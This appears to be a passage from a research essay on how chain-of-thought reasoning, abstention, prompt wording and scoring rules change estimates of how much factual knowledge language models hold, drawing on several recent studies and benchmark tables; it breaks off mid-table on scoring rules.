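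When a model lists the kings in order and then names Birendra as the tenth, it may or may not be recalling that fact. It may have stored the fact and needed the list to retrieve it, or it may have stored only who succeeded whom and found the tenth king by counting. Most people count in the same way with the alphabet. They know the order of the letters but have to recite it to find out that the tenth is J.

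If the model counted through the list to find the tenth king, the list did more than prime related facts. Once the first nine kings are in the prompt, the model only needs to know who succeeded Mahendra, the ninth. That is a different fact, and it may be easier to recall because the model may have read it many times. Any biography of Birendra would mention his father and predecessor.

One could check this by asking the model two more questions with reasoning off: who succeeded Mahendra, and which number king Birendra was. If it answers only the first correctly, it probably found the tenth king by counting. This test isn't conclusive, because a model can fail to recall a number it has stored.

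The question about Nepal asks for a single fact, but a model can answer it by counting. By listing the kings, the model has shown that it knows their order, but not necessarily that it stored Birendra's number. Some other questions that look like simple recall may be answerable in a similar way. This matters because Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking must mainly help with recall, since their questions each ask for a single fact and need no complex deduction.

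### Recalling the category first

If related facts help, a prompt that asks for them should help too. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* on eight pairs of models, each pairing an ordinary instruction-following model with a reasoning model. Some of the questions were multiple-choice questions about medical codes, such as what code 57.95 means in a classification of medical procedures. These codes form a hierarchy, in which codes beginning with 57 are for operations on the bladder and 57.95 is the replacement of a urinary catheter.

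The researchers used three prompts. The first asked only for the answer, and the second asked for the answer followed by an explanation. The third, which they call structured, told the model to recall the general category of the code, consider each option and then choose. They asked each question three times and scored the most common answer. The table shows the results on medical codes for DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

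| Prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.1% | 77.8% | 23.7 |
| Answer, then explanation | 63.2% | 79.0% | 15.8 |
| Structured | 71.7% | 79.2% | 7.5 |

The structured prompt removed about two-thirds of the gap. It hardly affected DeepSeek-R1, which goes through the hierarchy without being prompted to. The researchers conclude that ordinary models already have most of the knowledge, and that reasoning models are better at finding it.

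Zhang and colleagues call the middle prompt chain of thought, but it asks for the answer before the explanation, so a model that follows the instruction can't use the explanation to reach its answer. The nine-point improvement for DeepSeek-V3 must have another cause, such as the prompt's opening line, which tells the model that it is a medical research assistant.

The structured prompt also helps a model rule out wrong options, as well as recall facts. In the question about 57.95, the wrong options are a treatment for pressure in the eye, the fusion of a joint and a heart biopsy. A model that remembers only that 57 is for the bladder can rule out all three. When DeepSeek-V3 had to answer immediately, it chose the eye treatment. With the structured prompt, it chose the catheter and stated the full meaning of 57.95, but it could have copied that meaning from the options.

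Zhang and colleagues' other tests make it unlikely that elimination explains everything. For 94 questions about patent codes, they took the wrong options from neighbouring parts of the hierarchy, so that knowing the broad category wouldn't be enough. The structured prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 41.5% to 55.3%. On PopQA, which has no answer options, it raised accuracy from 43.0% to 56.9%, the same score as DeepSeek-R1. On a PopQA question about the capital of Poni Province, the model Kimi K2.5, with thinking off, answered "Boulounga" when asked only for the answer. With the structured prompt, it first wrote that Poni is in Burkina Faso and then correctly named Gaoua.

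DeepSeek-V3 and R1 have different weights, so the gap between them could partly reflect differences in what they have stored. DeepSeek-V3.1 allows a cleaner comparison because it is a single model with a reasoning mode. When asked only for the answer on medical codes, it scored 52.6% with reasoning off and 79.4% with it on. With reasoning off and the structured prompt, it scored 78.5%, so the prompt recovered nearly as much as the reasoning mode did. On PopQA, however, the two modes scored almost the same under every prompt, which doesn't fit the large gains that Gekhman and colleagues found on similar questions.

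Reasoning may help more when a model has to recall several levels in sequence. Zhang and colleagues gave models two patent codes and asked for the closest category that contains both. DeepSeek-V3 did better than the reasoning model R1 on the shortest paths through the hierarchy, but R1 did better on paths of four or more steps, though there were only 20 questions at each length. Gekhman and colleagues didn't find that reasoning helped more on complex questions, but their labels didn't measure how many facts a model had to recall in order.

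Zhang and colleagues also tried to show directly that reinforcement learning improves access to stored facts. They used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 731 questions about rare facts that the model had got wrong, then tested the model on 208 questions about common facts that it had failed three times. The two sets covered different kinds of fact, so the training couldn't have taught the model the test answers. Accuracy on the test rose from zero to 10.1%, compared with 1.0% after ordinary training on the same questions and answers.

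That is only 21 questions, and some may have been guesses. Twenty-five of the 208 questions asked for an occupation, religion, sport or country, which are fairly easy to guess. The training also rewarded any response that contained a correct answer, so the model might have learned to name several candidates. Still, guessing probably doesn't explain the whole difference from ordinary training.

### Two scores for one set of weights

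Switching reasoning on doesn't change what a model has stored. GPT-OSS-20B scores 45.2% on TriviaQA without reasoning and 60.1% with it. Both scores come from the same weights and measure how much the model can produce in each condition. In the formula A = e·r + (1 − e)·g, the share of facts encoded, e, stays the same. Reasoning can change the share of those facts that the model recalls, r, and its success rate on facts it hasn't encoded, g.

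A researcher can't tell from the two scores alone how much each of these changed. Suppose the model has encoded 70% of the facts and, without reasoning, gets 5% of the others right. Its direct-answer score then implies that it recalls 62% of the encoded facts. If reasoning improves only recall, that share rises to 84%. But if reasoning also raises the success rate on the other facts to 20%, through deduction and better guesses, the share rises to only 77%. To tell these cases apart, the researcher needs a separate test of what the model has encoded, or questions whose answers the model can't deduce or guess.

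For this reason, a comparison between two models can be misleading if only one of them reasons. Results with the structured prompt suggest that most of the 23.7-point gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 reflects how well each model recalls medical codes rather than how many it has learned. Similarly, if a developer uses chain of thought to label which questions a model knows but deploys a search agent that answers directly, the agent will get some of the "known" questions wrong.

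Even with reasoning, a model can know more than its score shows. After Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning, its accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. It also rose from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, which the training didn't include. The model's reasoning became slightly longer, but no better as far as the researchers could tell. Often it reached the right answer sooner.

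An answer counted as "direct" may still involve reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' answer-only prompt didn't stop DeepSeek-R1 from reasoning before it replied, so its 77.8% is a score with chain of thought. Switching off a model's reasoning mode doesn't always prevent reasoning either. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. With its thinking mode disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out some reasoning in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. For the five models whose thinking could be fully disabled, a strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of bare answers to open-ended questions from almost zero to about 40%, but also cut accuracy by about 15 points.

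Models gave bare answers more readily when the question asked for something like a fact, so reasoning within supposedly direct answers may be less of a problem in tests of knowledge. When it does occur, it makes the benefit of reasoning look too small. Researchers can check for it by reading what the model wrote before its answer. Calderon and colleagues told their models to give only the answer, but models may not always follow that instruction.

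## When does more reasoning distort the measurement?

Zhao and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning makes the measurement more complete, using 14 reasoning models from 2025. Once a model was already reasoning, longer reasoning usually added few correct answers. It often added wrong ones, because the models began to answer questions they had previously declined.

They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from the parametric part of FACTS and all 824 from FRAMES, a set of multi-hop questions (one asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died). The models had no search tool. The researchers lengthened the reasoning in whichever way each model allowed:

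- For GPT-5, o4-mini, gpt-oss-20b and similar models, they raised the "reasoning effort" setting from low to high.
- For Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, they raised the number of tokens the model could spend on thinking.
- For Qwen3 and smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop reasoning, up to 12 times.

The researchers told most of the models to answer only when sure, and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined over 80% of the questions when given this instruction, so the researchers dropped it for those two. Another model graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

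At high effort, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three sets. The main exceptions were the Gemini 2.5 models, which gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The smaller budget had often stopped them before they finished reasoning, and raising the budget again to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain. With 800 questions, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the experiment could have missed a gain of a point or two but not a large one.

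The share of wrong answers changed much more. On SimpleQA, it rose by over 15 points for GPT-5 mini as the model's reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. It rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Two models gave a smaller share of wrong answers, including Grok-3 mini, whose share fell by 4.4 points.

Every response is correct, wrong or an abstention, so if accuracy stays the same, a rise in wrong answers must come with an equal fall in abstentions. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this by comparing each model's responses at two levels of reasoning. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined at low effort. For Grok-3 mini, 93% of the answers that stopped being wrong became abstentions. Longer reasoning seldom led gpt-oss-20b to the correct answer on questions it had declined at low effort, so it was usually right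 to decline them.

These changes hardly affect the proxy if an evaluator counts correct answers, but they matter a great deal if the evaluator calculates accuracy only over attempted questions. At low effort, GPT-5 got 41.4% of the SimpleQA questions right and 14.9% wrong, so 74% of its attempts were correct. If high effort added 9 percentage points of wrong answers and no correct ones, that share would fall to 63%, even though the model had given just as many correct answers.

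The flat accuracy doesn't seem to result from telling models to be cautious. When the researchers repeated the SimpleQA test on several models without that instruction, more reasoning still made almost no difference to the accuracy of GPT-5 and o3-mini. Taking a majority vote over 15 samples also barely improved most models' accuracy, but it reduced wrong answers, mainly by turning them into abstentions.

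### Switching reasoning on and making it longer

These results don't necessarily contradict the evidence that reasoning helps recall, because they concern a different comparison. Gekhman and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues mostly compared long reasoning with shorter reasoning. In a footnote, Zhao and colleagues say that switching reasoning on can still help, but that the benefit of additional reasoning levels off.

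An appendix to their paper gives results for six models with reasoning off and with a small amount of reasoning. The table shows the SimpleQA results, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

| Model | Right: off → on | Wrong: off → on | Declined: off → on | Right among those answered: off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% | 45% → 74% |
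| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% | 8% → 9% |

GPT-5's accuracy doubled with an average of 477 reasoning tokens. Answering more questions can't explain the whole gain, because the share of questions it answered rose by only 11.7 percentage points, while the share it got right rose by 21.3. On FRAMES, where it had to combine facts, its accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%.

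The gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash is harder to interpret. With reasoning on, it got nearly twice as many questions right and declined half as many, but its success rate on the questions it answered hardly changed. It may have recalled more facts, or it may have declined less often when it could already recall the answer. Gekhman and colleagues' results are better evidence that reasoning improves this model's recall, because they sampled 100 answers per question. A model that only sometimes declines a question will usually answer it at least once in 100 tries.

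The last column can be misleading, as Qwen3-8B's results show. When the model reasoned, its success rate on the questions it answered doubled because it became more selective about which ones to answer, but it gave slightly fewer correct answers overall.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the levelling off to what the model's weights contain. A modest amount of reasoning may be enough to retrieve the facts the model has stored, and more reasoning can't supply arbitrary facts that it hasn't stored. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that filler text helped only up to a certain length.

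The researchers also tested the effect of more reasoning with and without a search tool, which lets the model bring in new information. They gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, whose answers depend on documents that are hard to find. With the search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left its accuracy unchanged and raised its share of wrong answers by over 10 percentage points.

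An evaluator who scores one answer per question therefore gains little from the highest reasoning setting. Long reasoning might still bring out correct answers that a model rarely gives, but an evaluator would need many samples to see them.

### Talking itself into an answer

Longer reasoning can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, gpt-oss-20b had to recall a detail of a researcher's career. At low effort, it considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it suggested that the AAAI, a scientific society, had recognized him "maybe in 2005". It then mentioned checking his CV and a list on the society's website, neither of which it could open. By the end it was "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong.

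Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. As further evidence, they report that the model's wrong answers appear earlier in its reasoning at high effort. On SimpleQA, the answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort.

These positions are fractions of the reasoning's length, though, and the reasoning at high effort was over eight times as long. If the reasoning behind wrong answers lengthened by that much, the model first mentioned the wrong answer later, about three times as many tokens in as at low effort. It also wrote much more text after that first mention, often repeating the answer, which gave it more opportunity to invent support.

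Gekhman and colleagues measured how often invented details go with wrong answers. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check each fact already extracted from its reasoning samples. They called a sample "clean" if all its facts were correct and "hallucinated" if at least one was false. They discarded samples that contained no facts or whose facts they couldn't verify.

| Question set | Correct after clean reasoning | Correct after reasoning with a false fact |
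|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

The gaps are large, but they don't show that false facts cause wrong answers. A model that knows little about an obscure band will probably get both the intermediate facts and the final answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared clean and hallucinated samples for the same question. They kept questions with at least ten samples of each kind and excluded those the model always got right or always got wrong.

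For each question, they then plotted the success rate after hallucinated reasoning against the success rate after clean reasoning, and fitted a line to the points. If false facts made no difference, the slope would be 1. It was 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. If we read these slopes as ratios, a false fact lowers the chance of a correct answer by about 15%, compared with 36% and 55% when all the questions are pooled. Much of the pooled gap therefore comes from differences in difficulty between questions.

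Even the smaller estimate may be too high, because random error in the clean success rates also flattens the line. If false facts had no effect and the true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected slope would be about 0.83 instead of 1 with ten clean samples per question, and 0.96 with 50. Some of Gekhman and colleagues' questions had many more than ten clean samples, so this error probably doesn't explain the whole result. Still, the average difference within each question would be a safer measure than the slope.

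Comparing samples for the same question also doesn't show whether a false fact in the reasoning causes the wrong answer. If a model confuses two bands at the start, that confusion can produce both a false fact and a wrong answer. To test whether the false fact itself causes errors, researchers could insert one into correct reasoning and have the model answer again.

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to state something false. If each fact has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a chain with three facts has no errors 86% of the time, and a chain with ten has none 60% of the time. Whether extra facts help or hurt depends on their reliability. When Gekhman and colleagues simulated choosing only samples that stated facts, expected accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 27.9% to 30.2%. Choosing only samples whose facts were all correct raised it to 31.3%, but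 this method uses web search to check the facts, so its score no longer measures only the knowledge in the model's weights.

A correct answer can also follow false reasoning, as it did in about a quarter of the hallucinated samples on SimpleQA Verified. The proxy counts these answers as knowledge, whether the model recalled the fact despite the error or guessed it.

### Answering only the easy questions

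A cautious model looks ignorant if we count declined questions as failures and knowledgeable if we leave them out. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) provides an unusually clear example because its questions concern facts that the models almost certainly hadn't stored.

They generated 200 multiple-choice questions from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025, after the training data of all five models ended, as far as they knew. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option, "Not enough information to answer". The table shows the results without search.

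| Model | Declined | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 77% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70% | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Mistral Small | 43% | 0.39 | 0.69 |

The two accuracy columns rank the models in opposite orders, and both orders follow how often the models declined to answer. The differences in the last column are small given the number of answers (Claude answered only 47 questions), so that ranking could be partly chance. Even so, we can't tell from these figures which model knows most.

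The relationship between the two figures is simple. Let a be the share of questions that a model answers, q its accuracy on those, and u the accuracy it would have on the rest if it had to answer them. Its accuracy if it answered everything would be

a·q + (1 − a)·u.

Accuracy on all questions, a·q, assumes the model would get every declined question wrong (u = 0). Accuracy on answered questions, q, assumes it would do equally well on the ones it declined (u = q). The true value usually lies in between, because models tend to decline the questions they find harder but would get some of them right. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the two figures are 0.19 and 0.79. If it guessed at random among the four answers on the questions it declined, it would score 0.38 overall.

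The value of u depends on the type of question. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, it was close to zero because almost all the extra attempts at high effort were wrong. On four-option questions, it should be at least 0.25 unless the wrong options are especially tempting.

Even if we knew u, the result wouldn't measure stored facts. The models couldn't have read these articles, yet they were right on 69–79% of the questions they answered, where random guessing would give 25%. One question asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi, and a model that knows roughly what gold and silver cost can make a good guess. A model that chooses to answer questions with clues like this can reach high accuracy on the questions it answers without having stored any of the answers. Some of the events may also have been predictable from earlier news.

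Abstaining does carry some information about what a model knows. On 200 general-knowledge questions, the same five models declined at most 0.5% and got 98.5–99.5% right. But a model may decline a question because of its wording, and what it does after noticing a gap in its knowledge also varies. Mistral Small had a search tool but didn't use it on 152 of 191 news questions, and it declined 90 of those 152. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the news questions that contained a time cue such as "recent" or a year, and on 82% of those that didn't. Differences between the models are uncertain because a coding error kept GPT-5 mini from receiving the instructions the others got.

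### How often current models guess

Recent models still differ greatly in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with a set of closed-book questions called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the set in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 open questions, and each model answers each question once, without tools.

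The company reports accuracy over all questions, along with a "hallucination rate" that Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. A model with 90 correct answers, 9 wrong ones and 1 abstention therefore has a rate of 90%, while a model with 20 correct answers, 40 wrong ones and 40 abstentions has a rate of 50%, despite giving more than four times as many wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions, so their figures aren't comparable with these.

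On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Astra also had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2, so its high rate doesn't mean that it knows little. At the start of November, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

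Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones, and does not penalize abstentions. If the score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, we can estimate how two of the leading models responded in early November.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
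| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Claude's share of correct answers was about 9 percentage points higher than Gemini's, so an evaluator using the proxy would conclude that Claude knows more. But Gemini declined or only partly answered 37% of the questions. If it had given its best guess on those and got a quarter of them right, the two models would have scored about the same. Gemini leads on the net score, 54 to 46, because that score also rewards a model for declining when it would have been wrong.

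A developer can change how often a model guesses without changing much of what it can recall. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy had risen only modestly. (The 51% isn't comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October.) When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that models guess so much partly because most tests reward correct answers and don't penalize wrong ones, which encourages developers to train models to answer every question.

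Artificial Analysis describes the hallucination rate as the tendency to guess when a model doesn't know the answer. It treats a model as not knowing whenever it doesn't answer correctly, so the rate relies on a version of the proxy. Some of the wrong answers probably concern facts the model had stored but failed to recall, as most of GPT-5's failures did in Calderon and colleagues' tests. The rate also excludes correct guesses, because they count towards accuracy.

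Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy, wrong answers and abstentions together, so that readers can tell whether a model produced more facts or only attempted more questions. An evaluator can also estimate u by asking the model for its best guess on the questions it declined, but some of the additional correct answers will be lucky guesses.

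## How much do the prompt, the phrasing and the scoring change the result?

In *Search Wisely*, Wu and colleagues compare search agents with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers without search. On TriviaQA, the model scores 0.288 when it answers directly, 0.032 when a prompt asks for a chain of thought, and 0.455 after reinforcement learning without a search engine. A chain-of-thought prompt doesn't reduce what the model knows, so these scores are not a direct measure of its knowledge.

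*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same three figures to three decimal places, so Wu and colleagues evidently took them from there. All three come from Qwen2.5-3B, but from two versions of it. For the prompted results, Jin and colleagues used the Instruct version, which its developers had trained to follow instructions, because the Base version didn't follow them well enough. The 0.455 comes from training the Base version, but the Instruct version reached 0.449 after the same training, so the mismatch makes little difference.

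The table shows how many of TriviaQA's 11,313 test questions each method would label "known", if a researcher labelled every question from one answer.

| Method | Version | Exact match | Questions labelled "known" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Instruct | 0.288 | 3,258 |
| Chain of thought | Instruct | 0.032 | 362 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | Base | 0.455 | 5,147 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | Instruct | 0.449 | 5,080 |

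The first two rows use the same model weights, yet at least 2,896 questions count as "known" in the first and "unknown" in the second. A researcher relying on the chain-of-thought row would conclude that the model needs to search to answer 97% of the questions.

### Why the chain-of-thought score collapsed

The format of the answers is the most likely reason that chain of thought lowered some scores. Jin and colleagues scored by exact match, which rejects a correct name if the model puts it in a full sentence. Smaller models are also worse at following formatting instructions, and their scores fell more. Chain of thought lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's TriviaQA score from 0.408 to 0.185, but lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score only from 0.531 to 0.495. On Bamboogle, a small set of multi-hop questions, chain of thought raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from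 0.160 to 0.432.

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested the same models in *ZeroSearch* and found no such drop in accuracy. They also used exact match, and the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-3B scored 30.6% on TriviaQA with direct answers and 33.6% with chain of thought. Jin and colleagues' score of 0.032 (3.2%) must therefore come from something in their set-up, such as the prompt or the way they extracted answers. The settings they describe don't include the wording of the chain-of-thought prompt.

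*s3* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful evidence because it reports two scores for the same answers. (This Jiang and Xu are not the pair who studied prompts for BERT in 2019.) One score is exact match, and the other is a lenient score that accepts an answer if the reference appears anywhere in it or if another model judges that it does. Here are the three teams' results for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model on TriviaQA.

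| Method | Jin and colleagues, exact match | Sun and colleagues, exact match | Jiang and colleagues, exact match | Jiang and colleagues, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 40.8% | 35.6% | 32.9% | 55.1% |
| Chain of thought | 18.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 60.6% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 53.7% | 45.8% | 53.4% | 60.2% |

The chain-of-thought score varies by 17 points between teams that used the same model, dataset and scoring rule. Sun and colleagues' scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests that they tested 500 questions. With a sample of that size, chance could explain a difference of two or three points, but not one of 17.

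In Jiang and colleagues' results, reinforcement learning raised average exact match over six datasets from 15.6% with chain of thought to 27.3%, while the lenient score fell slightly, from 32.3% to 31.4%. The training seems mainly to have taught the model to write answers that exact match accepts. It may also have improved recall somewhat. Lenient scoring favours long answers, which can mention the right name by accident, and the trained model probably wrote shorter ones, so it could have recalled more without a higher lenient score.

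Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, had a collapse similar to that of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. On Natural Questions, chain of thought lowered its exact match by 23 points, from 25.7% to 2.9%, but raised its lenient score by 13 points, from 48.1% to 61.5%.

None of the three teams reports a lenient score for the 3-billion-parameter model with chain of thought, so we can't say exactly how much of its steep drop in score came from answer format. Format probably accounts for most of the drop, but some answers may also have been wrong, since a small model's reasoning can stray from the question.

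*O²-Searcher* (2025) reprints the 0.288 and the 0.032, and *SD-Search* (2026) reprints the 0.449. A reader who finds the same score in several papers may think it has been replicated, although only one team measured it.

### Adding "think step-by-step"

A small change to the prompt usually matters much less than this. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt add the words "Think step-by-step and" before an instruction to give the final answer between tags. For GPT-OSS-20B, this raised accuracy by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions. The average gain over four models and both datasets was 0.8 points. The gain was statistically significant for three of the four models on TriviaQA, but only for GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions.

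On a set of mathematics problems, the same words didn't help the three smaller models, whose scores fell by 0.5 to 1.0 points, but GPT-5.2 gained 1.2 points, slightly more than it gained on either set of factual questions. Ma and Hewitt argue from the lack of improvement in mathematics that reasoning models have learned to reason well about mathematics but not about facts. But the words seem to have helped GPT-5.2, the strongest model they tested, in general rather than only on facts.

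All four models already reasoned by default, so the added words could have little effect. A more specific instruction can have a larger effect, as the structured prompt for medical codes did for DeepSeek-V3.

### Does training for recall reveal knowledge or add it?

Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning and scored it in two ways. The first was exact match. In the second, GPT-5 mini extracted a single answer from the model's reply, and the reply counted as correct if that answer contained a reference answer. The table shows both scores before training, after training, and after training with the step-by-step wording added.

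| Test set | Exact match: before → after → with added words | Extracted answer: before → after → with added words |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% → 63.6% → 62.1% | 60.1% → 70.0% → 70.6% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% → 18.2% → 15.1% | 30.7% → 34.9% → 36.5% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% → 17.0% → 14.6% | 25.5% → 27.6% → 28.2% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% → 3.3% → 3.1% | 3.5% → 4.1% → 4.2% |

On TriviaQA, exact match rose by 27.1 points and the extracted-answer score by 9.9, so most of the gain in exact match came from better formatting. This is expected, because the training gave full reward for an exact match and half for a reply that only contained the answer. After training, the step-by-step wording lowered exact match and raised the extracted-answer score on every set, though the differences on SimpleQA were tiny.

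The 9.9 points could come from better recall of facts the model already had, or from new facts it learned in training. The training method suggests better recall, because it never gives the model the reference answer. The model samples eight answers to each question, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing about the fact.

A comparison with ordinary fine-tuning also suggests that the model didn't gain much by memorizing. When Ma and Hewitt trained the model directly on TriviaQA's questions and answers, without reasoning, at most 26.3% of its answers to new questions contained the reference answer. Before this training, the model had scored 45.2% without reasoning. Training on thousands of facts therefore didn't help the model with other questions, and may have damaged its recall.

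But reinforcement learning can add facts through lucky guesses. With 20 plausible answers, eight random guesses will include the right one 34% of the time. Training then makes that answer more likely, and the model may store a fact it had only guessed. Ma and Hewitt trained on about 40,000 questions, and some of the test questions may ask about the same facts. The gains were smaller on the other datasets, perhaps because some of the improvement came from learning facts in TriviaQA, but those datasets are also harder.

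One of the trained model's answers shows how hard it can be to tell recall from guessing. The question was which country's largest hydroelectric plant is the Manuel M. Torres Dam. Before training, the model answered South Africa. After training, it considered Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia, returned to Mexico, and placed the dam on the Grijalva River in Chiapas. Mexico is correct, and the river and state suggest that the model had stored something about the dam. But it might have chosen another country in a different sample.

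I expect most of the 9.9 points to come from better recall, and some from learned facts and better guesses. A cleaner test would use questions about facts that don't appear in the training set.

### Changed answers behind a stable average

The results so far come from changing the instructions while keeping the question the same. Studies that reworded the question have produced results that seem to conflict with each other.

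Calderon and colleagues asked each WikiProfile question in two wordings, one close to the Wikipedia text and one more natural. They compared the distributions of scores under the two wordings in 104 tests and found no significant difference.

Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* that models often changed their answers. The researchers gave five copies of the same model different questions that required the same fact. For the Boardwalk question, one copy might get the original and another might be asked how the band that played its first gig there got its name. Each copy also answered the original question. The copies then compared answers in pairs over several rounds and could revise their own.

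Feng and colleagues treated a fact as known to the model if all five copies eventually agreed on the correct answer. Before the copies compared answers, 19.1% of their answers to the original question were wrong for these facts. The figure ranged from 11.4% for Claude 3 Sonnet on questions about popular subjects to 33.0% for Llama 3 70B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The researchers read 45 cases and linked 42% of them to large differences in wording. In another 22%, a wrong answer was more popular than the right one.

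Copies of the model may agree because one persuaded the others, so agreement doesn't prove that the model knows the answer. But in 50 cases where the model definitely didn't know the answer, the copies agreed on a wrong answer only 10% of the time. Usually they agreed that they didn't know, or didn't reach agreement.

The two studies differ partly in how much they changed the question. Calderon and colleagues compared two close paraphrases, while Feng and colleagues included questions about a fact from another direction. Feng and colleagues' other results suggest that this difference matters. They tested systems that collect five answers and abstain if the answers don't agree well enough. The table shows how often each abstained.

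| What the model was asked | Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The same question five times | 12.9% | 3.5% |
| Five paraphrases | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| Five different questions requiring the same fact | 34.2% | 12.1% |

Paraphrasing made the answers somewhat less consistent, and changing the question made them much less so, especially for Claude.

The studies also measured different things. Calderon and colleagues compared scores over many facts, and these scores can stay the same while answers to individual questions change. For example, a model could get the same score on 100 questions in two wordings but answer different questions correctly in each.

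| | Right under B | Wrong under B |
|---|---|---|
| Right under A | 50 | 15 |
| Wrong under A | 15 | 20 |

The model scores 65% under both wordings, so a test that compares the two distributions of scores shows no difference. Yet 30 of the 100 answers change between correct and incorrect, 15 in each direction, and these changes cancel out in the average. A researcher who counts a fact as known only if the model answers correctly under both wordings gets 50%, and one who accepts a correct answer under either gets 80%.

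For comparing two models, the stable average may be all that matters. For training a search agent, the individual labels matter.

Some of the 30 labels might have changed even without rewording. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, and a researcher labels the question by the majority of eight answers, two rounds with identical wording will give different labels 46% of the time. To measure the effect of wording, researchers should also repeat the same wording and compare how often labels change with and without rewording.

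### Scoring one answer five ways

Suppose the reference answer to the Boardwalk question is "Oasis" and a model replies, "Some people say Oasis, but it was The Stone Roses." The scoring rule determines whether the model gets credit.

| Rule | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the whole reply is "Oasis" after tidying | Wrong |
| Substring match | Whether "Oasis" appears anywhere | Right |
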